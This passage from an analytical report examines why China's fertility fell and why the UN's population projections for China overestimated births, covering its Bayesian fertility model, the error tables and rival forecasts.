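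Bai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A House for My Family*, found no direct effect of house prices on births. They compared Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020 as the required down payment changed, and found that higher down payments made couples less likely to have a first child. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. They designed the study to test down payments, so it is weaker evidence about prices, and a higher price also raises the cash a buyer needs at the start.

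Housing prices may also have opposite effects on owners and buyers. *Housing Wealth and Fertility in China* cites studies from the United States, Japan, Denmark and elsewhere in which greater housing wealth raised fertility. An average effect near zero could therefore hide a loss of births among people who do not own a home. Consistent with this, SCCEI's *China's Fertility Decline Is Driven by What Women Want*, a Stanford research brief, reports that the two-child policy produced far fewer extra births where housing was expensive, particularly among women who owned no urban property.

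Housing costs are a less convincing explanation for the most recent years, because births kept declining after house prices in China began to fall in 2021. Lower prices may have helped some buyers while making owners poorer and more cautious, but nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out.

There is much less evidence on schooling and childcare. Guo and colleagues describe a study based on a subsidy pilot in Hubei province, in which only payments above a certain amount raised people's intentions to have children. But intentions predicted births poorly in 2016 and may do so here too.

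Yi's evidence that household finances matter for fertility is correlational. Taiwan's TFR fell from 1.68 in 2000 to 0.72 in 2025, while households' disposable income fell from 67 to 55 percent of GDP. In mainland China the share is only 43 percent. But much else changed in Taiwan over those 25 years, including how many people married.

### Penalties at work and at home

In 2016, the two-child policy gave employers a reason not to hire tens of millions more women, who might now take leave for a second child. He, Li and Han tested this with a correspondence study, in which researchers send employers invented job applications and compare the replies. According to a review by Guo and colleagues, they found more discrimination against women who had become eligible for a second child. Other studies in the review found that the policy reduced women's employment, working hours and pay, and that more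 women moved into short-term or flexible jobs.

The policy may therefore have discouraged some of the births it allowed. It could even have discouraged first births, since an employer may now expect a childless woman to take leave twice. That would help explain why first births fell so fast after 2016, but it is a guess. These studies measure how the prospect of children harms women's jobs, and none estimates how many births this harm prevented.

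The evidence on housework is even thinner. Guo and colleagues cite research linking unequal gender norms in East Asia to low fertility and childlessness. But women had far more children when inequality at home was worse, so it can explain a fall only together with something that changed. That was most plausibly women's education and earnings, which gave them more to lose by becoming mothers. Grandparents do some of the work at home. One study in the review found that the birth of a second child led grandparents to provide more childcare and raised their rates of depression.

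### Desired family size and the one-child norm

People who grew up without siblings may regard one child as normal. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Intergenerational Impact of Birth-Control Policies on Fertility*, put this idea into a simple model of a woman's choice:

*satisfaction = ln(consumption) + γ ln(children) − σ |ln(children) − ln(her mother's children)|*

Here γ is how much a woman values children, and σ is how much she dislikes having a different number from her mother. A woman with γ = 0.25 who could afford ten children if she bought nothing else would have 2.0 on average with σ = 0. With σ = 0.05, she would have 2.3 if her mother had three, but 1.7 if she was an only child. Her income and the cost of children are the same in both cases, and no law limits how many she has.

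Provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times, which made it possible to test the model. The mother of a girl who was five when the policy arrived had already had several years to have another baby, while the mother of a girl born a year after it arrived had none. Mothers in the later group had 0.33 fewer children, and in the 2020 census their daughters had up to 0.22 fewer than the daughters in the earlier group. The later group's daughters also said they would want fewer children if there were no limits, as did the generation after them, although the mothers' own wishes had not changed.

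This is strong evidence that women from small families tend to have small families themselves, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The daughters were born in the 1970s and were already 36 to 46 when the limits ended, so they had done most of their childbearing under the rules. Guo, Lin and colleagues found that daughters had two-thirds of a child fewer for each child their mothers did not have. Yin's *Intergenerational transmission of fertility* found a much smaller effect of 0.034 to 0.068 children for each additional sibling. If women born in the 1990s have two fewer siblings than women born in the 1960s, Yin's estimate lowers their fertility by about 0.1. The estimate from Guo, Lin and colleagues would lower it by 1.3, more than the whole gap between replacement fertility and the current TFR. Their figure is larger partly because it includes imitation among women of the same age.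 They attribute at least 20 percent of the effect to mothers alone.

Survey answers on ideal family size depend partly on how many children the government allows. *How genuine are sub-replacement ideal family sizes in urban China?* follows the same people before and after the two-child policy was announced in October 2015. It finds that the average ideal rose by about 0.2 children among married people aged 20 to 39.

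The average ideal number of children has barely changed since. In 2022 it was 1.86, within the range of surveys from before the two-child policy and about 0.7 above actual fertility, according to the demographer He Dan in China Daily's *Dragon year expected to give 'baby bump' to falling birthrate*. A stable ideal cannot explain why the TFR fell by more than 0.7 between 2017 and 2022. Low ideals limited how high fertility could be, but other causes determined how far below the ideal it fell. The Stanford brief does report that average desired fertility is falling among women of childbearing age, though that may reflect a differently worded question or younger women replacing older ones in that age group.

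### The pandemic and job prospects

Births fell by 18 percent in 2020, the largest yearly drop of the period, but the pandemic could have caused little of the drop. The epidemic began to disrupt life in China in late January, and children conceived after that were due in October or later, so most babies born in 2020 were conceived before then.

The pandemic had more effect on births in the following years. NLI Research Institute reports that birth rates among women in their early twenties dropped quickly after the pandemic began, and many couples postponed weddings until 2023. But the pandemic was probably not the main cause of low fertility, because births did not make a lasting recovery after it ended. There were 1.6 million fewer births in 2025 than in 2022, the last year of strict pandemic controls.

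In interest.co.nz, Yi lists high youth unemployment among the causes, and graduates without secure jobs could plausibly put off marriage. But the argument rests on timing, and youth unemployment rose in the same years as the pandemic and the property slump. A few years of national data can't separate their effects.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

China's neighbours reached very low fertility without a one-child limit. In 2022 the TFR was 0.87 in Taiwan and 0.78 in South Korea, against 1.09 in China, according to Carl Minzner's commentary in a collection by Minzner, Goodkind and colleagues. Japan's had fallen to 1.15 by 2024.

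South Korea is the closest parallel. Births there fell 47 percent, from 438,000 in 2015 to 230,000 in 2023, according to KIHASA, a South Korean government research institute. Marriages fell by about 40 percent between 2013 and 2023, according to CFR's *Marriages in China Crash, Portending Deeper Demographic Woes*. Over the same decade, Chinese marriage registrations fell 43 percent, from 13.47 million to 7.7 million. The decline also breaks down similarly in the two countries. *A decomposition of declining crude birth rate in South Korea* (2022) finds that fewer married women and a shrinking, ageing group of potential mothers lowered the birth rate, while births within marriage raised it.

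Given these figures, the one-child policy is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese fertility is near 1.0 today. China shares long school days, expensive cities, rapid growth in women's education and a strong taboo on births outside marriage with Japan and South Korea. But its fertility fell this low while it was much poorer. MERICS's *When giving birth is a national duty* puts China's GDP per person at about $23,000, far below Japan's or South Korea's. The one-child norm may therefore have contributed, as may the speed at which China expanded its universities and cities.

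South Korea's recent rise in fertility to 0.80 births per woman is a poor guide to China. KIHASA attributes the additional births partly to a larger group of people entering their early thirties and partly to weddings delayed during the pandemic. In China, by Yi's count, the number of women aged 20 to 30 fell from 111 million in 2012 to 73 million in 2024.

### Postponed births and lost births

Up to 2016, a forecaster could reasonably conclude from the marriage figures that women were only postponing marriage, and that the TFR would partly recover when the postponement ended. *On the Quantum and Tempo of Women First Marriages in China* removes the effect of timing and finds that, in every year from 1970 to 2016, 95 to 100 percent of women would eventually have married.

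Completed families had become smaller. Women aged 45 to 49 in 2015 had an average of 1.62 children, according to Yang and colleagues, who also cite a forecast of 1.7 for women born between 1976 and 1986. That forecast is well above the total fertility rates recorded while those younger women were having children, which were 1.18 in the 2010 census and 1.05 in the 2015 sample survey. Postponed births explain part of the gap, and uncounted children probably explain some of it too.

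Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Trends in cohort fertility among Chinese women*, measure how many postponed births women later had, comparing each cohort with women born in 1967. If a later cohort has had 0.3 fewer first births per woman by age 26 but only 0.05 fewer by age 40, it postponed 0.3 births per woman and recovered 0.25, and the remaining 0.05 is probably permanent childlessness. In a 2017 survey of almost 250,000 women, each successive cohort postponed more and recovered less. But recovery of first births was still fairly strong, and recovery of second and third births had improved slightly, probably because of the looser rules.

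Childlessness rose most among urban and better-educated women, mainly because fewer had a first child between 18 and 29. The average number of children fell most among rural women with little schooling. Zhang, Jia and Wang add in *Delayed Marriage and Childbearing* that the 2010 and 2020 censuses show childlessness rising among married women as well as single ones.

The youngest women in Wang and Jiang's study were born in 1987 and were about 30 when surveyed. Women born in the 1990s, who matter most for births today, have not finished having children, but even with a generous allowance for postponement, their families would be small. If the average age at birth is rising by 0.2 years every year, the TFR is a fifth lower than it would be with stable timing, so a TFR of 0.97 would be adjusted to 1.21. If the average age is rising by 0.3 years every year, the adjusted figure is 1.39. Recovery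 on that scale would require women to have in their late thirties the children they did not have in their twenties, and the trend across cohorts is in the other direction.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2015

| Cause | How researchers have tested it | Visible before 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer women | Census counts | Yes |
| Later, rarer marriage | Decompositions and a marriage-market model | The direction, but not the later speed |
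| Housing costs | Natural experiment, comparisons of cities over time | High prices, but not the 2016 spillover |
| Schooling and childcare costs | Surveys, a subsidy pilot | Yes, roughly |
| Penalties at work | Job-application experiment, studies of pay | In part; they grew after 2016 |
| Low desired family size | Surveys, some following the same people | Yes |
| One-child norm | Natural experiments with very different results | As a suspicion |
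| Shortage of women | Marriage-market model | Yes |
| Pandemic | Timing of births | No |
| Weak job prospects | Correlation | No |

The effect of later marriage on fertility was already visible in the 2010 census. Yang and colleagues calculated that the total fertility rate that year would have been 1.61 instead of 1.18 if women had still been marrying as they did in 1990. The weak response to the selective two-child policy was another warning that fertility could stay low.

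The official projection of 14.33 million births for 2025 would have been closer, but still much too high, if it had accounted for the decline in marriage. From 2000 to 2020, the unmarried share of women aged 25 to 29 rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would rise from 27 percent in 2015 to 39 percent in 2025, and the married share would fall from 73 to 61 percent. If the official projection assumed unchanged marriage patterns, and if births fall in proportion to the married share, this correction lowers the projection to 12.0 million and removes a little over a third of the error.

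Some of the remaining 4 million births were lost because marriage declined faster than it had between 2000 and 2020. Extending a straight line through the figures for those two years gives an unmarried share of 37 percent in 2023, but Yi reports 43 percent.

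## How the long-range projections were made and revised

In its 2019 revision, the United Nations projected that China would have 1.065 billion people in 2100. It lowered the figure to 767 million in 2022, according to a column by Yi in the Taipei Times (2023), and to 633 million in 2024, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). Most of this reduction of 432 million came from the UN expecting today's young women to have fewer descendants, as China's actual population hardly changed over those five years.

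The UN's projection of world population in 2100 was 10.9 billion in the 2019 revision, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), and is now 10.2 billion. China alone accounts for about three-fifths of the net cut.

The UN Population Division still listed the 2024 revision as its latest in October 2026, but some news reports use older figures. *China: Population sinks for fourth year in a row*, a summary of the 2025 results, gives a projected population of 800 million for 2100. That number probably comes from the 2022 revision, whose projection Alleo.it's *Fattori chiave sul declino della popolazione cinese* (2023) rounds to "below 800 million".

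### Successive revisions for China

The regular UN revisions used to stop at 2050. For later dates, the United Nations published separate long-range projections. It based six sets on revisions from 1968 to 1998 and another on the 2002 revision.

In the table below, the figures for 2004 and 2006 come from two UN Population Division wallcharts, *World Population 2004* (2005) and the chart for 2006. Wang and colleagues compare the 2008 and 2010 revisions and give the peak from 2017, and Cai (2012), in *China's Demographic Prospects*, adds details for 2010. Wang Tao (2021), in *China's Demographic Challenges for the Next Decade (Part 2)*, reports the 2019 peak, and percentages in BioEdge imply the population for 2050. The 2022 figures for 2050 are from Alleo.it and The Hindu's *Decoding the UN report on population trends, estimates* (2022), which give slightly different numbers. Most of the 2024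 row comes from *China Population* on Population Clock, a website that republishes demographic data. Populations are in billions and exclude Hong Kong and Macao.

| Revision | TFR | Peak population | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.7 in 2000–2005 | – | 1.392 | – |
| 2006 | 1.7 in 2005–2010 | – | 1.409 | – |
| 2008 | – | 1.463 | About 1.415 | – |
| 2010 | Lower than in 2008 | 1.396 in 2026 | 1.295 | – |
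| 2017 | – | 1.442 in 2029 | – | – |
| 2019 | – | 1.464 around 2031 | About 1.40 | 1.065 |
| 2022 | – | 1.426, falling from 2022 | 1.313–1.317 | 0.767 |
| 2024 | 1.01 in 2024, 1.18 in 2050 | 1.43 in 2021 | 1.27 | 0.633 |
| Outcome | About 0.97 in 2025 | 1.413 in 2021 | – | – |

In its 2010 revision, the UN lowered China's projected peak population by 67 million and its projected 2050 population by 120 million. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower estimates of current and future fertility. The 2010 revision came closer to the outcome than any other published before the population peaked, but its projected peak was still 17 million too low and five years too late.

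Later revisions were less accurate. By 2017 the UN had raised its projected peak for China's population by 46 million, and in 2019 it added another 22 million. In that 2019 revision, two years before the population began to shrink, the UN expected it to grow for another twelve years and reach a peak 51 million higher than the actual one.

The UN's projection of China's 2020 population was less accurate in its 2019 revision than in its 2006 revision. In 2006 the UN projected 1.421 billion people, 10 million more than the 2020 census counted. In 2019 it projected 1.439 billion, 28 million more than the census count.

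The UN came to think that the 2010 census had missed about 30 million people, and its population figure for 2020 was too high by almost the same number, so the census is a likely reason for the error. The brief rise in fertility under the two-child policy may also have misled the UN.

### The rule before the model

The UN assumed a recovery from low fertility long before it had a statistical model to calculate one. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects* (2001) explains that, in the 2000 revision, countries with fertility at or below replacement were projected to reach the completed family size of their women born in the early 1960s by 2045–2050. Where the UN lacked that figure, a country's TFR would rise to 1.7 if it was below 1.5 and move to 1.9 otherwise.

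For the more developed regions as a whole, this meant that fertility would fall from 1.57 children per woman in the late 1990s to 1.50 in 2005–2010, then rise to 1.92 by mid-century. Four years later the UN had lowered the mid-century figure to 1.84.

The dispute over China's birth count affected both the estimate of current fertility and the fertility assumed for 2050. Starting from the official total fertility rate of 1.8, the fallback rule gave a rate of 1.9 for 2050. Starting from the 2000 census figure of 1.22, it would have given 1.7.

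### The fertility model

Starting with its 2010 revision, the UN used a Bayesian model developed by Raftery, Ševčíková, Alkema and colleagues. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) divides a country's fertility history into three phases: high and roughly stable fertility, a long decline, and a period after the decline. Nearly every country has left the first phase, so projections need only the other two.

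In the decline phase, the model subtracts an amount from the TFR every five years and adds a random error. The amount depends on the current TFR and follows a double logistic curve, which joins two S-shaped curves so that the decline starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again. In an invented example, a country's TFR might fall over five years by 0.2 from a level of 6, by 0.7 from 4, and by 0.1 from just above 2.

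Each country has its own curve, but the model treats all the curves as variations on a common world pattern. The curve for a country with a short or unreliable record therefore depends heavily on what happened elsewhere. This is useful for a country in the middle of its fertility decline, since many others have already completed theirs.

After the decline, the model uses a different equation:

*f(t+1) = m + r × (f(t) − m) + error*

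Here f(t) is the TFR in one five-year period and f(t+1) the TFR in the next. The symbol m is the level fertility drifts towards, and r is the share of the gap between f(t) and m that remains after five years. The error is a random number that averages zero. The 2014 paper set m at 2.1, roughly replacement fertility, and estimated r at 0.89 and the standard deviation of the error at 0.10.

For a country with a TFR of 1.0, the gap to 2.1 is 1.1. After five years, 89 percent of that gap, or 0.98, remains, so the expected TFR is 2.1 − 0.98 = 1.12. The middle column below repeats this step with the errors set to their average of zero. The last column uses the same r but sets m to 1.4.

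| Year | TFR if m = 2.1 | TFR if m = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2030 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 2040 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| 2050 | 1.49 | 1.18 |
| 2075 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| 2100 | 1.91 | 1.33 |

The gap between the TFR and m halves about every 30 years. The TFR rises because m is above the starting level of 1.0, and it would stay at 1.0 if m were also 1.0. The calculation does not include any effect from cheaper housing, earlier marriage or a new subsidy.

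The UN has since moved away from a single m of 2.1. In 2012 it changed its projections for several low-fertility countries, after demographers objected that the model was logical but didn't fit social experience. *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017) describes a version that gives each country its own m and r where its record allows. A country that has not entered the third phase gets world average values, so its projected recovery is based on countries that have already had one.

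*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) notes that the UN now expects an average of 1.4 children per woman by 2100 in countries whose populations have already peaked. Setting m to 1.4 in the simple equation gives 1.18 for 2050, the same as Population Clock's figure for China. The exact match is partly luck, because the UN now works in single years and estimates its own values of m and r.

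The choice of m makes a large difference over a century. At a constant TFR of 1.0, the daughters of 1,000 women have 228 daughters of their own who live to childbearing age. At a constant TFR of 1.4, they have 448, almost twice as many.

### The case for a recovery

Fertility has risen from low levels in other countries. A country enters the model's third phase once its TFR has fallen below two and then risen over two consecutive five-year periods. By 2010, 21 countries had entered this phase: 19 European countries, the United States and Singapore.

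A second argument is that women cannot postpone births indefinitely. Once the average age at childbearing stopped rising, China's TFR would rise from 0.97 to between about 1.2 and 1.4, according to the rough timing adjustment given earlier. Fertility could therefore reach the UN's figure of 1.18 for 2050 without any change in the number of children Chinese couples want.

South Korea's TFR rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 two years later, which shows that a TFR below 1.0 can rise. Starting from 0.72, the equation with m at 1.4 takes five years to reach 0.80. 华侨网's *全球65歲以上人口首超5歲以下兒童，人口結構迎來歷史性拐點* (2026) attributes the rise in births to government spending, but part of it probably came from delayed weddings, which cannot raise the TFR for long.

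### The case against a recovery

The model's original estimate of how strongly fertility recovers came only from 21 countries where fertility had already recovered. It excluded places where fertility had fallen and stayed low, such as Hong Kong, which had a TFR of only 0.9 in 2000–2005 and 1.0 in 2005–2010 on the UN wallcharts. The 21 countries had only 54 five-year periods of data between them, an average of about 13 years each, and the UN used these to project fertility to the end of the century.

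Even in those countries, the recovery didn't always last. Singapore was the only Asian country in the group and the one most like China. The UN's charts show that its TFR had already started to fall again, from 1.4 in the early 2000s to 1.3 in the following five years.

More recent data make the assumption look even weaker. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published a study of more than 200 countries and territories since 1950, which found that the long-run fertility trend was still downward in 219 of them and that none showed clear signs of lasting stability, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). If that is right, the rises before 2010 only interrupted a decline, and a model that treats them as a return towards replacement will project too many births.

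The UN assumed that Japan's fertility would recover, but it fell instead, to a TFR of 1.15 in 2024. C-Fam, a campaign group that opposes abortion, objected that the UN projected a rise from 1.3 to 1.81 by 2050 without explaining how it would happen. The objection was sound, though C-Fam has a political interest in the subject.

Zhang Junni, in *China's Demographic Crisis and the Return to 400 Million*, points out that China's TFR fell from 1.3 to 1.01 in three years, while the same fall took South Korea 17 years. A fall that fast could partly reflect postponed births, which would favour a recovery, but it also means small families became normal very quickly.

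Yi adds that fertility is lower in the more crowded districts of Tokyo, London, New York and Shanghai. Chinese cities average 8,900 people per square kilometre, compared with about 6,000 in Tokyo and 800 to 2,000 in built-up parts of the United States. He thinks a recovery would require rebuilding Chinese cities at lower density. That conclusion goes well beyond his evidence, because the same pattern would appear if couples who want children move to the suburbs, as they may. Still, crowded housing is one of several conditions that won't improve just because fertility is far below the long-run level forecasters assumed.

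It seems reasonable to assume some recovery in fertility by 2050, but there is much less support for assuming that the recovery will continue for another fifty years. Cai made a related point about the 2010 revision, writing that China's demographic future depended on whether it could raise its fertility over the next few decades.

### Prediction intervals

The UN derives its medium variant and its prediction intervals from the same simulated fertility paths. Each path uses different random errors and different plausible values of the model's parameters. A 95 percent interval leaves out the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the results. Its width depends on how much past fertility departed from the model's curves.

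With the values from the 2014 paper, the interval is about 0.20 on either side of the expected TFR after five years and 0.26 after ten. It stops widening at about 0.43 because the pull towards m limits how far the errors can accumulate. For a country with a TFR of 1.0 in 2025, the interval for 2100 is roughly 1.5 to 2.3. On these values, it is practically impossible for the country to stay at 1.0 for the rest of the century, since its TFR in 2100 would be more than four standard deviations below the expected value.

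China's TFR was around 1.7 in the late 2010s, so the equation with m at 2.1 gives an expected value of 1.74 for the following five years, with a 95 percent interval of 1.55 to 1.94. The average for 2020 to 2024 in the World Bank and UN series was 1.08, more than six standard deviations below the expected value. Setting m at 1.4 lowers the expected value only to 1.67. Even a low variant set half a child below 1.74 would have been too high.

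This roughly tests the method, not the UN's official interval for China. China wasn't among the 21 countries, so the UN simulated part of China's future fertility with the curve for the decline phase, which has different errors. But an interval around 1.74 would have had to be more than three times as wide to include 1.08.

The early versions also calculated their intervals as if past fertility were known. This was a particular problem for China, where estimates of the TFR in 2000 ranged from 1.22 to 1.8. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) adds a layer to the model that treats each survey or census estimate as an imperfect measurement of an unobserved true TFR, and estimates past and future rates together. *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (2022) adapts this method to annual rates.

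Including uncertainty about the current estimate can widen an interval considerably. Suppose the standard deviation of the current estimate is 0.15 and that of the five-year error is 0.10. After five years the first has shrunk to about 0.13, and the combined standard deviation is 0.17 (the square root of 0.13² + 0.10²). The 95 percent interval grows from 0.20 on either side to 0.33. This reflects the uncertainty better, but it is still only half of what was needed to cover China's fall after 2019.

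For the 2024 revision, Sun (2024) reports a 50 percent chance that China will lose more than half its population by 2100. In the UN's central projection, China loses 786 million people, or 55 percent, so the probability should be somewhat above 50 percent. Both figures depend on how far fertility is assumed to recover. A lower assumed level would shift the whole range of projections downward and raise the probability of losing more than half the population.

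### Yi Fuxian's smaller China

Yi has long said that the UN overestimates China's population, and he was right about the direction of most of its errors. In the Taipei Times in 2023, he wrote that the UN's projections for China were "wrong every time" and that the population began to decline in 2018, four years earlier than the official figures show.

His claim about the current population is much more radical. In an earlier column in the Taipei Times (2021), he estimated that China had about 1.28 billion people in 2020, some 130 million fewer than the census reported, which would mean that India already had more people. He argues that the official total implies an average TFR of 1.7 to 1.8 from 2006 to 2019, which he considers implausible while the government was limiting births. He adds that ethnic minorities, who were exempt from the one-child policy and had no need to hide children, had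 a TFR of only 1.66 in 2000 and 1.47 in 2010.

He may be right that 1.7 to 1.8 is too high, since women in their forties reported about 1.6 children each in the 2020 census. But lowering the TFR from 1.75 to 1.6 over those 14 years, with about 17 million births a year, removes only around 20 million people. Removing 130 million would mean that about a quarter of all births recorded over three decades never happened, and that women had about 1.2 children each, well below the 1.6 they reported.

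The evidence from minorities is also weak, because their fertility rates come from the 2000 and 2010 censuses, which missed many small children. Minority parents had less reason to hide a child, but local officials could still leave births out, and families who moved for work were hard to count.

Yi makes a similar argument about 2016. A sample survey that year showed 13 million births and a TFR of 1.25, and he says the government later inflated the number to 18.83 million. The higher figure followed the 2020 census, which found children that earlier surveys had missed, so the undercount could explain the revision without deliberate exaggeration.

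His short-range forecasts deserve more credit than his population count. The top of his range for births in 2025 was 120,000 below the recorded number, much closer than the UN's projection. But he knew that marriages had collapsed in 2024, which the UN did not know when it published its projection that July. His 2025 forecast doesn't depend on his claim that 130 million people are missing.

### Other forecasts

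The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute at the University of Washington, published a rival world population forecast in 2020. Its figure for 2100 was 2 billion below the UN's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections*. The UN projected 10.9 billion people for 2100 at the time and has since lowered that to 10.2 billion, about a third of the way towards the institute's figure. The revision suggests that the institute was right to forecast a smaller population than the UN did, although the actual population in 2100 is not yet known.

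Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, about thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN projects. They estimate that the world TFR may already have fallen to 2.2 or less in 2026. Because more children die young in poor countries, replacement fertility for the world is slightly above 2.1, so a TFR of 2.2 could already be below replacement. Their estimate is close to the UN Population Division's figure of 2.25, and they disagree with the UN mainly about whether the decline will slow.

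*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* uses neural networks, which learn patterns from past data, instead of prescribing a recovery, so m doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The underlying problem remains, because no country has yet spent a century at a TFR near 1.0, so the networks have no such history to learn from either.

Some forecasts still assume far more births than China has. The *Country Profile* from the Pardee Center, a forecasting group at the University of Denver, puts the population at 1.419 billion in 2026 and the birth rate at 7.35 per 1,000 people, which implies 10.4 million births. China had 7.92 million births in 2025, and Liang Jianzhang estimates about 7.7 million for 2026. The profile's population figure is also about 14 million higher than the 1.405 billion that Caixin Global reports for the end of 2025.

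In June 2021 Wang Tao reported that some experts expected China's population to peak as early as 2025 or 2028, at 1.44 to 1.45 billion, which was earlier than the UN projected. The population peaked in 2021.

The table shows the error in each forecast whose outcome is known. A positive error means the forecast was too high. The UN's mid-2025 population figure comes from StatisticsTimes' *Population of China* (2026). The outcome for that date is the average of the official totals at the start and end of 2025.

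| Forecast | What it predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2006 revision | 1.421 billion people in 2020 | 1.411 billion | +10 million |
| UN, 2010 revision | Peak of 1.396 billion in 2026 | 1.413 billion in 2021 | −17 million, 5 years late |
| UN, 2017 revision | Peak of 1.442 billion in 2029 | 1.413 billion in 2021 | +29 million, 8 years late |
| UN, 2019 revision | Peak of 1.464 billion around 2031 | 1.413 billion in 2021 | +51 million, 10 years late |
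| Experts cited by Wang Tao, 2021 | Peak of 1.44–1.45 billion in 2025 or 2028 | 1.413 billion in 2021 | +27 to 37 million, 4 to 7 years late |
| UN, 2024 revision | 1.416 billion people in mid-2025 | 1.407 billion | +9.5 million |
| UN, 2024 revision | 8.7 million births in 2025 | 7.92 million | +0.78 million |
| Yi, April 2025 | 7.3–7.8 million births in 2025 | 7.92 million | −0.1 to −0.6 million |

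Poor fertility forecasts look more accurate when judged by total population, because most people who will be alive in ten years are alive already. An error of 51 million is less than 4 percent of China's population. A wrong fertility assumption shows up much sooner in births. Within a year and a half of publication, the UN's projection for 2025 proved about 10 percent too high for births but less than 1 percent too high for population.

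### Errors in the starting data and in assumed fertility

*World Population*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, cites a 2000 National Research Council study that found the largest part of past errors in short-term projections came from the estimate of the starting population. Between 1951 and 1996, the UN's yearbooks revised their estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times, thirteen of them upwards.

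According to Buettner, the UN changed its projection of the world's 1980 population by about 1 billion people in only three revisions during the 1950s, largely because better data had arrived, especially from China.

A little over half of the 51 million error in the UN's 2019 revision was already in its figure for 2020, which was 28 million above the census. The rest came from overestimating later growth. The UN expected the population to grow by 25 million between 2020 and its peak, but it grew by less than 2 million. The split is approximate, because some of the 28 million were births that the UN had assumed for the years just before 2020.

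The starting data account for almost all of the error in the 2024 revision's total population. The UN put China's population about 10 million above the official figure in mid-2024 and 9.5 million above it a year later. Its figure for births was also too high, but one year's error in births is too small to change the total much.

Over longer periods, the fertility assumption matters more than errors in the starting population. An error of 28 million in 2020, about 2 percent of the population, would lower a projection of 1.065 billion for 2100 by about 21 million if it were spread evenly across all ages. The UN cut that projection by 298 million between 2019 and 2022. If the people missing from the count were mostly girls and young women, the effect would be larger, because they would have had children and grandchildren. Even three times the simple estimate would leave nearly four-fifths of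 the cut to other causes, mainly lower fertility.

Forecasts of the number of old people are much more reliable than forecasts of births or total population. In its 2000 revision, the UN expected the number of Chinese aged 80 or over to rise from 11.5 million to 99 million by 2050. That forecast didn't depend on future births, because everyone who would be in that age group by 2050 was already alive when the UN published it.

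A fertility model's accuracy in other countries may be of limited use in judging its forecasts for China. Ellison and colleagues published a model in 2020 that forecasts completed family size, and applied it to 30 countries. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* reports that it was about as accurate as the best existing methods, particularly in countries without a recent structural shift. China's birth limits and marriage patterns were both changing quickly after 2015, so a method that works best when past trends continue had little chance of forecasting those years accurately.
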